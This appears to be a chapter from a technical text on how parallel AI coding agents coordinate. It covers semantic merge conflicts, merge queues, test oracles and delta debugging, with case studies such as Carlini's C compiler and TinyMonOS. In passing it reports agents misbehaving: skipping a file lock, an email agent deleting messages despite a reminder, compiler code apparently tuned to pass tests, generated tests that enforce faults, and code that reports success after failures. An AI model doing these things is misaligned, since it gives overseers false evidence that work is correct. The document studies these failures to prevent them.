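Some failures after a clean merge are easy to see, because a compiler error or a crash can reveal a wrong name or parameter. The most dangerous mismatches raise no error, like the shop's mix-up of cents and dollars. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) looked for behavioural failures after clean merges by running hidden tests on the combined code. According to Mediratta and colleagues, its pairs of agents interfered with each other in most of the tasks, which came from the web framework Django.

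Even tests of the assembled program can give a misleading score. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 dependencies in 19 tasks from real projects, such as a function that one agent writes and another calls. For each dependency, the researchers wrote separate checks for the part that provides something, the part that uses it, and the two together. They tested ten open-weight models in five arrangements.

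In one arrangement, specialist agents worked in parallel under a manager that could give advice but not edit the code. The combined programs passed 48.0% of the ordinary tests on average, but satisfied only 18.8% of the dependencies. Of the 190 results, 32 passed at least 80% of the tests but satisfied fewer than half of the dependencies, and 26 of those 32 satisfied none.

The two scores aren't directly comparable. The ordinary tests give partial credit, while a dependency counts only if every check on the combined code passes. Tasks also have fewer than three dependencies on average, so one mistake can lower the dependency score by a large share. But the 26 results with no working dependency show that a program can have a high pass rate even when its parts don't work together. Someone who reads only the pass rate could mistake these programs for nearly finished ones.

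The results also suggest that teams are most useful for weaker models. Six of the ten models did better on the ordinary tests in their best team arrangement than alone. Four did worse, including Qwen3.8-27B, which passed 93.6% of the tests alone and 86.7% in its best team. *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, found a similar pattern. Teams scored 20 points higher than a single agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.2 points higher with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. A stronger model gains less from help with its own part, but the interfaces between parts still have to match.

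### Rules and shared records

Better coordination can remove much of the loss. Relic, built by Du and colleagues, turns repeated problems into rules that the software enforces. An agent that notices a problem proposes a rule, and the system checks the proposal. Once approved, the rule can assign a reviewer, require up-to-date test results or block a merge.

In one project, repeated interface failures led to a rule that an agent must compare any changed interface with its written contract and provide current test results before approval. The rule later applied to 12 pull requests, 11 of which were eventually merged. On the same project, a team without Relic accepted 168 changes but merged only two pull requests, while the team with Relic accepted 118 and merged 76.

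Du and colleagues then tested Relic on a sample of CooperBench tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 in every arrangement:

| Arrangement | Pairs solved, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Two agents with Relic | 28 |
| One agent with both features | 26 |
| Two ordinary agents | 13 |

The gap between 28 and 13 is strong evidence that the loss from working in pairs is avoidable, but the gap between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one. Relic's agents also reviewed each other's work, tested the combined code and submitted a single joint patch, while the ordinary pairs had their changes merged at the end, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules the agents proposed.

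On the full benchmark, Relic solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks that Du and colleagues considered valid, compared with 74.4% for the published team with a lead. That advantage is less convincing because the team used GPT-5.5 rather than Opus 4.6, and Relic's developers decided which tasks to exclude while their runs were under way. Before any exclusions, Relic solved 63.0% of the 616 tasks for which it had an official result, and the team solved 63.5%.

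Another experiment gives better evidence for enforcement. Du and colleagues gave new agents a fixed set of rules from earlier work. The agents passed 25.4% of the behavioural checks without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. This result is consistent with the case of the email agent that deleted messages despite a reminder. In the main experiment, which covered ten software projects, Relic completed 19.8% of the groups of related requirements, compared with 14.1% for a similar team without the rules, but it used about 70% more tokens.

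Duplicate work needs a different kind of coordination. In Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, agents claim tasks through records stored in the Git repository. Sarkar compared three arrangements with 32 simulated agents:

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Temporary claims on tasks | 64% | 3.84 |
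| Claims and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Claims alone helped less than one might expect because they only prevent two agents from doing the same task at the same time. After the first agent releases its claim, another can repeat the task unless a record shows that it is finished.

The simulated agents followed a fixed program and always checked the record, so the fall to 0% shows that the method works when every agent follows it. Language models may skip the check, as some of Cursor's agents did when they changed a shared file without taking the lock. Agents can also duplicate work under different task names. In the Vuls example, the agent handling the software labels didn't know that another agent was adding the hardware, so it added the hardware itself. Each agent had a valid claim to its own task, so a record of tasks would have shown no overlap.

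### From two agents to a large project

CooperBench and ParallACT use tasks chosen because they conflict with each other, so they measure how often agents fail when their work overlaps, but not how often work overlaps in an ordinary project. Mediratta and colleagues state that ParallACT does not estimate how common such conflicts are.

A project with 100 workers has 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of those pairs share an interface that nobody has settled, and 23% of that group merge cleanly and then fail, the project has about 11 such defects. If only 0.1% share an unsettled interface, it has about one. The 23% is a rough estimate from the two-agent tests, which provide no estimate of how many pairs share an unsettled interface. That number depends largely on how well the orchestrator divides the work.

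Evidence about larger groups is limited. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every agent independently had the same chance of success, the two-agent result would imply about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. If instead every pair of agents had the same independent chance of clashing, success would fall to about 32% and 10%. The measured values lie between these predictions, so adding agents seems to have caused some additional clashes, but fewer than the pairwise prediction implies. With so few tasks, extending this trend to hundreds of agents would be risky.

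Simulations don't settle the question. In one by Muku, up to 32 scripted agents had to rewrite the same file. When the agents had no coordination or only received warnings, the number of conflicts was one less than the number of agents. A planner prevented all conflicts. But an orchestrator would rarely give so many agents the same file.

Large projects have some advantages over these benchmark tasks. An orchestrator can write contracts, put dependent tasks in order and send faulty work back, while most of the parallel pairs had one chance to produce compatible code. But every benchmark task comes with a test that exposes the failure, and a new program may not. In a large project, other agents can also build on a mismatch before anyone finds it.

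It also becomes harder to give an orchestrator a view of the whole task as a project grows. The planners behind Cursor's split-brain designs were much like ParallACT's unaware agents. The two halves of a program can conflict even when the workers under each planner agree perfectly.

A project manager can estimate what share of contracts is missing by sampling pairs of workers and checking whether their code shares an interface that no contract covers. GitHub conflict rates are a less complete guide because they leave out changes that merged cleanly but didn't work together.

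## Merging the parts

Merging is the first time that separately written parts have to work as one program. A successful merge in Git means only that Git could combine the text.

### How a three-way merge works

To merge two branches, Git uses the latest version of the files from each branch and the last version the branches had in common, called the merge base. If a line appears in branch A but not in branch B, either A added it or B deleted it, and the merge base shows which.

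Git merges in three steps:

1. It searches the history for the merge base.
2. It compares the merge base with each branch, line by line, and lists the lines each branch changed.
3. It builds the result from the two lists. If both branches changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict and leaves the choice to someone else.

Suppose two agents edit the shop's settings file:

| Merge base | Branch A | Branch B | Result |
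|---|---|---|---|
| `currency = "USD"` | No change | No change | `currency = "USD"` |
| `tax_rate = 0.08` | `tax_rate = 0.08875` | No change | `tax_rate = 0.08875` |
| `max_items = 50` | `max_items = 100` | `max_items = 100` | `max_items = 100` |
| `free_shipping = 50` | `free_shipping = 75` | `free_shipping = 100` | Conflict |

The example assumes that unchanged lines separate the settings, because Git also reports a conflict when two branches change neighbouring lines. It also reports one if one branch edits a file that the other deletes, or if both create a file with the same name but different contents.

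Git treats code as lines of text and does not run or interpret it. A function and a call to that function are often in different files, and Git does not record that the call depends on the function.

### Three kinds of conflict

A textual conflict is one that Git reports. In a build conflict, Git combines the text but the result does not compile. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles but behaves wrongly.

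Suppose one branch renames the function `unit_price` to `price_before_tax` and updates every existing call. Another branch adds a refund page that calls `unit_price`. The branches changed different lines, so Git merges them without a conflict. In a language such as Rust, this is a build conflict, because the compiler reports the missing function. Python looks up the name only when it reaches the call, so the shop starts normally and the refund page crashes when the first customer opens it. In Python, the same edits are a semantic conflict, and only a test that opens the refund page would reveal it.

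A change of meaning is harder to notice because nothing crashes. Suppose one branch changes `unit_price` to include tax, and it still returns a whole number of cents. Another branch adds a checkout page that adds tax to the result of `unit_price`. After the merge, a customer buying a $19.99 item is taxed twice and pays $23.69 instead of $21.76. The types match, and each branch passes its own tests.

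Two branches can also conflict even when neither changes an existing function's name, parameters or result. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, one agent adds a cache of prices so that the program doesn't have to read the database each time, and changes the existing update function to discard the old copy. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database. After the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, but the program still returns the cached price of 100.

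### How often clean merges failed for human programmers

Da Silva et al. (2022), in *Build conflicts in the wild*, note that most research on merging covers textual conflicts. An important exception is *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* by Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), which examined past merges in nine open-source projects. Three of the projects had substantial test suites that the researchers could run, so for those they also built and tested the merged code:

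| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Build failures | Test failures | Failures among merges without a textual conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 4.8% |
| Perl 5 | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 33.9% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 16.4% |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 9.3% |

Of the 1,428 merges without a textual conflict, 133 (9.3%) failed to build or failed a test. Brun and colleagues give this share as 33%, but they divided by the 399 conflicts of all kinds instead of the 1,428 clean merges. Their text also mentions 5,355 merges, which does not match the table. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun et al., 2013), the journal version, repeats both figures.

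The average of 9.3% mostly reflects Git, which accounted for 80% of the merges. The range from 5% to 34% better shows how much projects can differ.

Even within these projects, the true rate of build and semantic conflicts could be higher than reported, because a merge counts as successful if no test covers the behaviour it broke. It could also be lower, because a branch that was already failing before the merge could count as a conflict. Brun and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers commit only code that passes its tests.

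A merge can cause a failure even when Git finds no conflict, as one of the Voldemort failures shows. A developer combined an active branch with one that nobody had edited for 48 days, and the two differed by 63,413 lines. The merge made a configuration file invalid, and a test that had passed on both branches failed.

### What the studies of agents measured

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, collected 142,652 pull requests by five coding agents. They were able to simulate merging 107,026 of these into their target branches and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of those merges.

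They left out pull requests that had already been merged, because Git keeps no record of conflicts that developers resolved beforehand. Only about 15% of the pull requests in the original dataset remained. A conflict is one reason to abandon a pull request, so the conflict rate among all pull requests may well be lower than the rate they measured. The measured rate also can't be compared directly with the 16% that Brun and colleagues found across nine projects, because that study counted only merges that developers completed.

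Conflicts were less common in small changes. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, then levelled off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized changes.

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) merged pairs of pull requests that were open simultaneously in the same repository, because a pull request can conflict with its target branch even when no other agent is working. Of the 716 pairs they could test, 19.8% of those from the same coding product conflicted, compared with 41.7% of those from different products. The 19.8% figure is more relevant to most projects, because the same product wrote both pull requests in 99.5% of all simultaneous pairs.

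The gap does not prove that mixing products causes conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The conflict rates were 28.3% for pairs from the same product and 43.3% for pairs from different products, a difference that could be due to chance.

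They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests' authors had not changed any of the same files. A tool that compares text can still find a conflict in such a pair, because one branch may include someone else's changes made after the merge base, the last version the two branches have in common. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version of the shop and edits `prices.py`. On Wednesday, a third agent's change to the same lines joins the main branch. Agent B starts from Friday's version and edits only `invoices.py`. The merge base is Monday's version, so Wednesday's change to `prices.py` counts as part of B's branch and conflicts with A's edit.

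Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by applying both authors' changes directly to the merge base, without the other changes their branches had picked up. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They could not check how many pull requests would have conflicted with the main branch anyway, as A's would in the example. They also deliberately included many pairs from different products, so 47.3% is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

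An orchestrator can prevent textual conflicts by giving each worker its own files, but only if the workers start from the same commit or regularly update their branches.

### Why these rates do not measure semantic conflicts

All three studies of agents' pull requests recorded only the textual conflicts that Git reported, and did not build the merged code or run its tests. A textual conflict can also be harmless, such as when two agents add different entries at the same place in a list.

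In the human data, projects with more textual conflicts did not always have more failures among clean merges. Git and Voldemort both had textual conflicts in 17% of merges, but clean merges failed more than three times as often in Voldemort. Perl 5 had the lowest rate of textual conflicts, at 8%, and the highest failure rate among clean merges. Three projects with different test suites can't establish a pattern, but these results make textual conflicts a doubtful substitute for tests.

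*Passes Alone, Fails Together* measured semantic conflicts directly. A model wrote code for pairs of tasks taken from past pull requests to Django. When every version had to pass the same tests, only 1 of 834 runs contained a failure caused by combining the changes. Many combinations had seemed to fail at first because the researchers ran more tests on the combined code than on each change alone, and some changes already failed the other task's tests before they were combined.

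The researchers then constructed tasks in which one change altered a function that the other used. In 105 of 108 runs, the combined code failed a test that each change had passed alone. The high rate in the previous section therefore applies only to tasks designed to produce the problem. The low rate comes from pull requests that Django's developers had already reviewed and made compatible. The rate for agents working on a new project is probably between the two, but the evidence doesn't show where.

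### Merge often, in order of dependency

Frequent merging gives conflicts less time to develop. Brun et al. found that 93% of textual conflicts arose between branches that could have merged cleanly earlier. Of the branches that could merge cleanly, 20% later conflicted.

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Uber merged changes to its apps, a change based on a version one to ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch. Many agents working at once can change a repository more in an hour than a human team would in a day, so the number of commits a branch has missed probably predicts breakage better than the branch's age.

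The orchestrator should merge an interface change before the work that relies on it, as Muku's planner does. The agent that wrote the dependent work then updates its branch and runs its tests against the real interface.

Some changes have to be merged together, such as the two halves of the shop's switch from dollars to cents. A system that tests one change at a time would reject each half, so the orchestrator should submit both as a single change.

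Agents often fail to discover these relationships. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 18 queues of 32 or 33 pull requests. The researchers had written the pull requests so that some conflicted, some depended on others and some worked only as a group. The models had to decide which to merge and in what order. They left an unsafe combination in the shared code in 226 of 324 runs and handled the entire queue correctly in only 8.

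On the main score, which measured how well a model handled related pull requests, models got between 41% and 67%. This rose to between 78% and 99% when they received a correct list of the relationships. The models almost always respected the relationships they had recorded, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding them. These queues contained far more interactions than an ordinary project would, and newer models may do better. But an orchestrator that divided the work already has information about many of the dependencies and should pass it on to whoever merges the results.

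Another option is to avoid simultaneous work on the same files, which Subramanian and colleagues simulated using the histories of 97 repositories. Doing every task one at a time increased the total time by a median of 167%. Delaying only the tasks that would overlap, with perfect knowledge of the files involved, increased it by 33%. An orchestrator would have to predict the overlaps, so its delay would probably be longer.

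### Test the combined version with a merge queue

Suppose two branches each passed all their tests this morning, and an agent merges the first. The second branch's results no longer apply to the program it is about to join, even though its own code has not changed. A merge queue prevents this mistake by testing each change together with everything that will go in before it:

1. An agent submits a finished change, which joins the end of the queue.
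2. The queue creates a temporary version with the current main branch, the changes ahead in the queue and the new change.
3. It builds that version and runs the tests.
4. If they pass, and the changes ahead have gone in, the new change joins the main branch. If they fail, the change goes back to its author.

Testing one change at a time is safe but slow. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days.

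GitHub's merge queue and GitLab's merge train save time by testing several changes in parallel. For three changes, they simultaneously test the main branch with the first change, with the first two, and with all three. This works well as long as most changes pass. Juloori, Lin and colleagues point out in *CI at Scale* (2025) that if an early change fails, the later ones need new tests without it, even if they are unrelated to it.

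A queue could prepare for every possible outcome, but *n* changes would need 2ⁿ − 1 builds, which is 65,535 builds for 16 changes. Uber's system instead predicts which builds it will need and lets changes that don't affect each other merge separately. Juloori and colleagues report that better predictions reduced testing resource use by about 53%.

One way to run fewer tests is to test a whole batch of changes once and split it only if the test fails. Large batches fail more often, so this saves the most test runs when nearly all changes are sound.

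A merge queue catches build conflicts, but it catches a semantic conflict only if a test fails. If the shop has no test for the checkout total, a merge queue will let the double tax through. Xiong and colleagues ran three simple queues that accepted whatever passed the public tests. None produced a safe result for any of the 18 repositories, because hidden checks found problems the public tests had missed.

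### Treat a resolved conflict as new code

When Git reports a conflict, an agent can usually produce a version that compiles, but that version may differ from anything either author wrote or tested. Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the code the projects eventually used. Choosing one side or keeping both would have reproduced 76.2% of the passages exactly, so almost a quarter needed something else.

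Choosing one side of a merge conflict can also be wrong, since it may silently discard the other author's requirement. If the conflict markers are gone, that shows only that the agent made a choice. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, adding a small model to resolve conflicts raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory tasks only from 14% to 16%.

Later edits by an orchestrator carry a similar risk. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes 12 cases in which an orchestrator edited a module that a subagent had written. After each edit, at least five hidden tests that had passed began to fail. These cases show that an agent with a view of the whole project can break a working part. The researchers may have selected them because of the failures, so the cases don't show how often such edits cause damage.

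The agent that resolves a conflict should have the two original requests and the contract, if there is one. It should commit its resolution separately so that a reviewer can compare it with both branches. The result should pass both branches' tests before it enters the merge queue.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

With *k* branches, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of branches, so sixteen agents with one branch each produce 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs.

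Checking all 120 pairs of 16 branches for textual conflicts would usually take only seconds, since Git took a median of 0.02 seconds per pair in the records of Subramanian and colleagues. Running the tests takes much longer. If each run takes 30 minutes, testing every pair would take 60 hours of computing time, compared with half an hour for one test of all 16 branches together.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured how the risk of breaking the main branch grows with the number of changes that affect the same parts of a program. With two such changes, there was a 5% chance that the last one worked alone but broke the main branch when combined with the other. With 16, the chance was 40%, which is lower than the 54% expected if the last change had an independent 5% chance of clashing with each of the other 15.

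Pairs can also pass while three changes together fail. Suppose the shop's agents make these changes:

- Agent A adds a price cache, which stays off unless a setting turns it on.
- Agent B adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database.
- Agent C turns on every performance setting, including the one for the cache.

Three changes can work in pairs but fail together. For example, change A adds a price cache that is off by default, B adds a bulk update that doesn't clear old prices from the cache, and C turns the cache on. A and B work together because the cache is off. A and C work because the existing update function discards old prices. B and C work because there is no cache to turn on. With all three changes, a bulk update leaves old prices in the cache, and customers pay the wrong amount. Sixteen branches contain 560 groups of three, which would take 280 hours to test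 at half an hour each.

One test run on the complete combination can expose the mistake if it updates a price in bulk and then reads it back. If the run fails, the orchestrator can find the change at which the failure first appears by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. For 16 changes this takes four more runs, as long as later changes don't hide the failure. But if the agents' changes went in alphabetically, the search would identify agent C's change, which only turned on the cache. An agent that saw only this result might turn the cache off again and leave the faulty bulk update in place.

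## Testing the assembled system

A merge queue catches only the faults that its tests detect. Agents often write these tests right after writing the code, so the tests can contain the same mistakes.

### Tests that share the code's assumptions

Every test needs a test oracle, which is the source of the correct answer. For the shop's invoice module, the oracle was the agent's own assumption that prices arrive in dollars, so its test could not show that the assumption was wrong.

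Human programmers have the same problem, and having a colleague write the tests partly solves it. A second agent running on the same model is a weaker safeguard, because it may well interpret an unclear instruction the same way the first did. If it also reads the finished code, it may assume that what the code does is what it was meant to do.

Models write tests that catch fewer faults when they have seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks and had five models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Giving a model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it only the code.

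Extra tests didn't make up for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it could see the code and was prompted to check its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was 97% to 98% in both cases. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found only a weak link between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from faulty code. The better method missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues left out the easiest ones, so both detection rates are lower than they would be for a typical mix.

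A wrong test can also outlast the session that produced it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026). Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In one case, the fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

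Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and ordinary test generators would have discarded them because they keep only tests that pass. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the rates may differ for current agents. In an assembled program, correcting the shop's invoice module would make its old test fail, and an agent that has to make every test pass might put the mistake back.

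Models can write useful tests, though. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models with relevant project context detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the models, because bugs that existing tests miss are more likely to enter a project's history. For the shop, a sensible precaution is to have an agent write the tests from the contract, in a session with neither module in its context.

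### The test for cents and dollars

This Python test sends the example order from the shop's contract through both modules:

```python
def test_order_to_invoice():
    order = "mug, 3, $19.99"
    items = parse_order(order)
    invoice = print_invoice(items, tax_rate="0.08875")

    assert "Subtotal: $59.97" in invoice
    assert "Tax: $5.32" in invoice
    assert "Total: $65.29" in invoice
```

With the original mistake, the subtotal is $5,997.00, and the first check fails.

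The test starts from the text a customer would send, so its author does not have to assume a unit. The author calculates the expected amounts outside the program. If the author had instead multiplied the parser's price by the quantity, the expected subtotal would also have been 5,997, and the test would have passed. A test that ordered only a free item would also pass, since the item costs $0.00 in either unit.

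### Anthropic's C compiler

A large program has too many expected results to calculate by hand, but a trusted program that does the same job can supply them. Anthropic relied on one when its agents wrote a C compiler in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in Rust over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

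The project had no orchestrator, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, worked in its own copy of the repository, merged the result and released the claim. A new session then began with an empty context.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents with inaccurate tests would solve the wrong problem. The test program printed only a few lines, to save context, and had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample varied between agents but stayed the same for each one, so that an agent could tell when it had broken something.

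Near the end of Carlini's compiler project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. He set up continuous integration and stricter rules to keep such changes out, but doesn't report how much this helped. When he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke features that had been working.

The agents could easily divide the work while many separate tests were failing. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

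Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as the test oracle. A compiler translates each source file separately, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. Carlini's test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If the kernel failed, the program switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

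Some pairs of files still failed when the new compiler compiled both, although each file worked when GCC compiled the other. Carlini does not explain why. The code the new compiler generated may have used more memory than GCC's. A fixed memory area might have room for one such file's functions but overflow when functions from both files call each other. In that case, neither file would contain a wrong instruction.

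The finished compiler could build the database SQLite and the game Doom, but it needed GCC to compile part of the Linux kernel's x86 start-up code, because its own output for that part was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs.

Chris Lattner, who started the compiler project LLVM, examined the code later that month. He thought the agents had kept a coherent structure across the whole system and that the result resembled a competent textbook compiler. But he also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem, and he concluded that the compiler would not "generalize well beyond its test-suite" (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

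Random tests partly support this criticism. Regehr's research group created Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that write random C programs to expose compiler errors. In an early trial, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs (Regehr, 2026). Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, used another tool to shorten each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the cause.

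After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no further mistranslations. The compiler's test suites had missed some basic mistakes, but those mistakes were not built into its design. Regehr is sure that more faults remain in the parts of C that the random programs don't use.

A reference compiler can be wrong too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues report that every compiler they tested with Csmith silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. When two compilers disagree, somebody has to check the language standard to see which is right.

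### Delta debugging

Carlini used delta debugging to find the pairs of files that failed together. Zeller (1999) used the method in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* to find which of many code changes had caused a failure. For the kernel, each "change" is switching one file from GCC to the new compiler.

Repeatedly halving the set of files does not work if the failure needs one file from each half, because both halves pass. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives a procedure that handles this case:

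1. Divide the files into two groups and test each group alone. If one fails, keep only that group and start again.
2. If every group passes, test all the groups except one, leaving out each in turn. If the remaining groups fail, discard the one left out and repeat this step.
3. If none of these tests fails, divide the files into twice as many groups and test again.
4. Stop when every group is a single file and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

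Suppose a kernel has eight files and fails only when the new compiler translates both file 3 and file 6. GCC compiles every file not listed in the second column:

| Test | Files compiled with the new compiler | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 3 4, then 5 6 7 8 | Both pass | Divide into four groups |
| 3–6 | 1 2, then 3 4, then 5 6, then 7 8 | All pass | Leave out one group at a time |
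| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Fails | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | Passes | Put 5 and 6 back |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | Fails | Discard 7 and 8, then divide into single files |
| 10–13 | 3, then 4, then 5, then 6 | All pass | Leave out one file at a time |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | Passes | Put 3 back |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | Fails | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | Fails | Stop, because 3 and 6 each passed alone |

Checking all 28 pairs of the eight files could take more tests than this, and the difference grows quickly with the number of files. A thousand files form 499,500 pairs, which would take 347 days to test at one minute each. For 1,024 files, delta debugging would need at most 74 tests if only one pair causes the failure and every test gives a clear result.

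Random selections can easily miss a faulty pair of files. If the new compiler builds a random 10% of the files in each test kernel, it builds a given file in one test in ten, but a given pair in only about one in a hundred. This may be why Carlini still had to look for faulty pairs after the agents had fixed the individual files.

Delta debugging takes longer when tests give no clear result, for example because a kernel doesn't build. Zeller calculates a worst case of *n*² + 3*n* tests, or about a million for 1,000 files, but in practice the method usually needs far fewer. When an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, his tool reduced the page to a single line in 57 tests.

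The method finds only one cause at a time, so the agents have to repeat it after each repair. A smaller set may also fail for a different reason than the original, so the test should check that the program crashes in the same place.

Faults that involve several changes can remain for years in ordinary software too. Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury studied GNU Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, and found that a third of its regressions took more than two years to fix. Two thirds of those long-lived regressions came from interactions between changes.

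### What revealed the defects in TinyMonOS

Few projects record how they found each defect. An exception is TinyMonOS, a small operating system reported in November 2026. Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, had one agent running Claude Sonnet 5 write the system as well as the assembler, compiler and linker that build it. The code came to about 12,000 lines, and the session went through three compactions. Monperrus then had other agents search the full record for every defect the first agent had encountered. They found 113 in the product:

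| What first revealed the defect | Defects |
|---|---|
| Building the program | 40 |
| The agent reading its own code | 34 |
| Checks that started the whole system or had the compiler rebuild itself | 18 |
| Small tests of the assembler, compiler and linker | 11 |
| Running a program by hand | 6 |
| Screenshots | 4 |

Of these defects, 45 (40%) were silent, meaning the faulty part gave no error message. One made the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter "b", so the system deleted a character whenever somebody typed that letter. When a test entered the command `build`, the screen showed `uild`. The test caught the defect because it compared the output with the expected text, whereas a test that checked only for crashes would have missed it.

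Two errors could also cancel out. The assembler incorrectly encoded an instruction that multiplies an array index, so programs calculated the wrong position in memory. One test wrote values to an array and read them back, and it passed because it used the same wrong position both times. The error was discovered only when a program tried to read an array that the Linux kernel had written, and could not open its input file.

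The shop could have the same problem if one agent wrote the functions that save and load prices. If the save function wrongly multiplied each price by 100 and the load function divided it by 100, a test that saved and reloaded a price would pass, but another company's accounting program would read the wrong amount from the saved file.

Starting the whole system also exposed a faulty assembler command that the boot loader needed, so the machine could not start. The agent had written the small tests itself and had overlooked the command, so none of them used it.

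The agent also checked whether the new compiler could reproduce itself, which required neither expected results nor another trusted program. GCC compiled the new compiler once. The new compiler then compiled its own source code, and the resulting compiler compiled it again. The two self-compiled versions had to match byte for byte. But a compiler that makes the same mistake each time can pass this check, so the agent still had to start the operating system.

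Another 12 defects were in the tests and tools. One check printed `IDENTICAL` even though an earlier step had failed, and a test runner skipped a program because nobody had entered its expected result. Monperrus therefore recommends first running a test on a working system and treating a missing result as a failure.

The table covers only one session and only the defects the agent noticed, so it does not show what share of all defects each check would find. The commit messages are even less complete, mentioning only 59 of the 113 defects.

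Silent failures can also come from code that is meant to handle errors. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 by human programmers for patterns that conceal failures, such as reporting success after data could not be saved. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious warnings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files. The warnings came from an automatic scanner and were not confirmed as defects. An agent can test for this problem directly by making a save fail on purpose and checking whether the program reports the failure.

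### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

Correct output doesn't mean that a program is safe from attack. In September 2026, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, reported on seven agent systems, which had attempted 150 Python tasks that involved known types of security weakness. Of the 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the available functional checks but triggered a security warning. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as insecure:

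| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection or kept a dangerous function | 82 |
| The agent introduced a new weakness | 52 |
| The agent added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 |

In one case, a program inserted a user's text into a system command, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

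Other weaknesses began before any agent wrote code. In one file-reading task, the planning agent did not specify that users may open files only in a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked only that the function worked. A test based on the same plan would also have missed the weakness.

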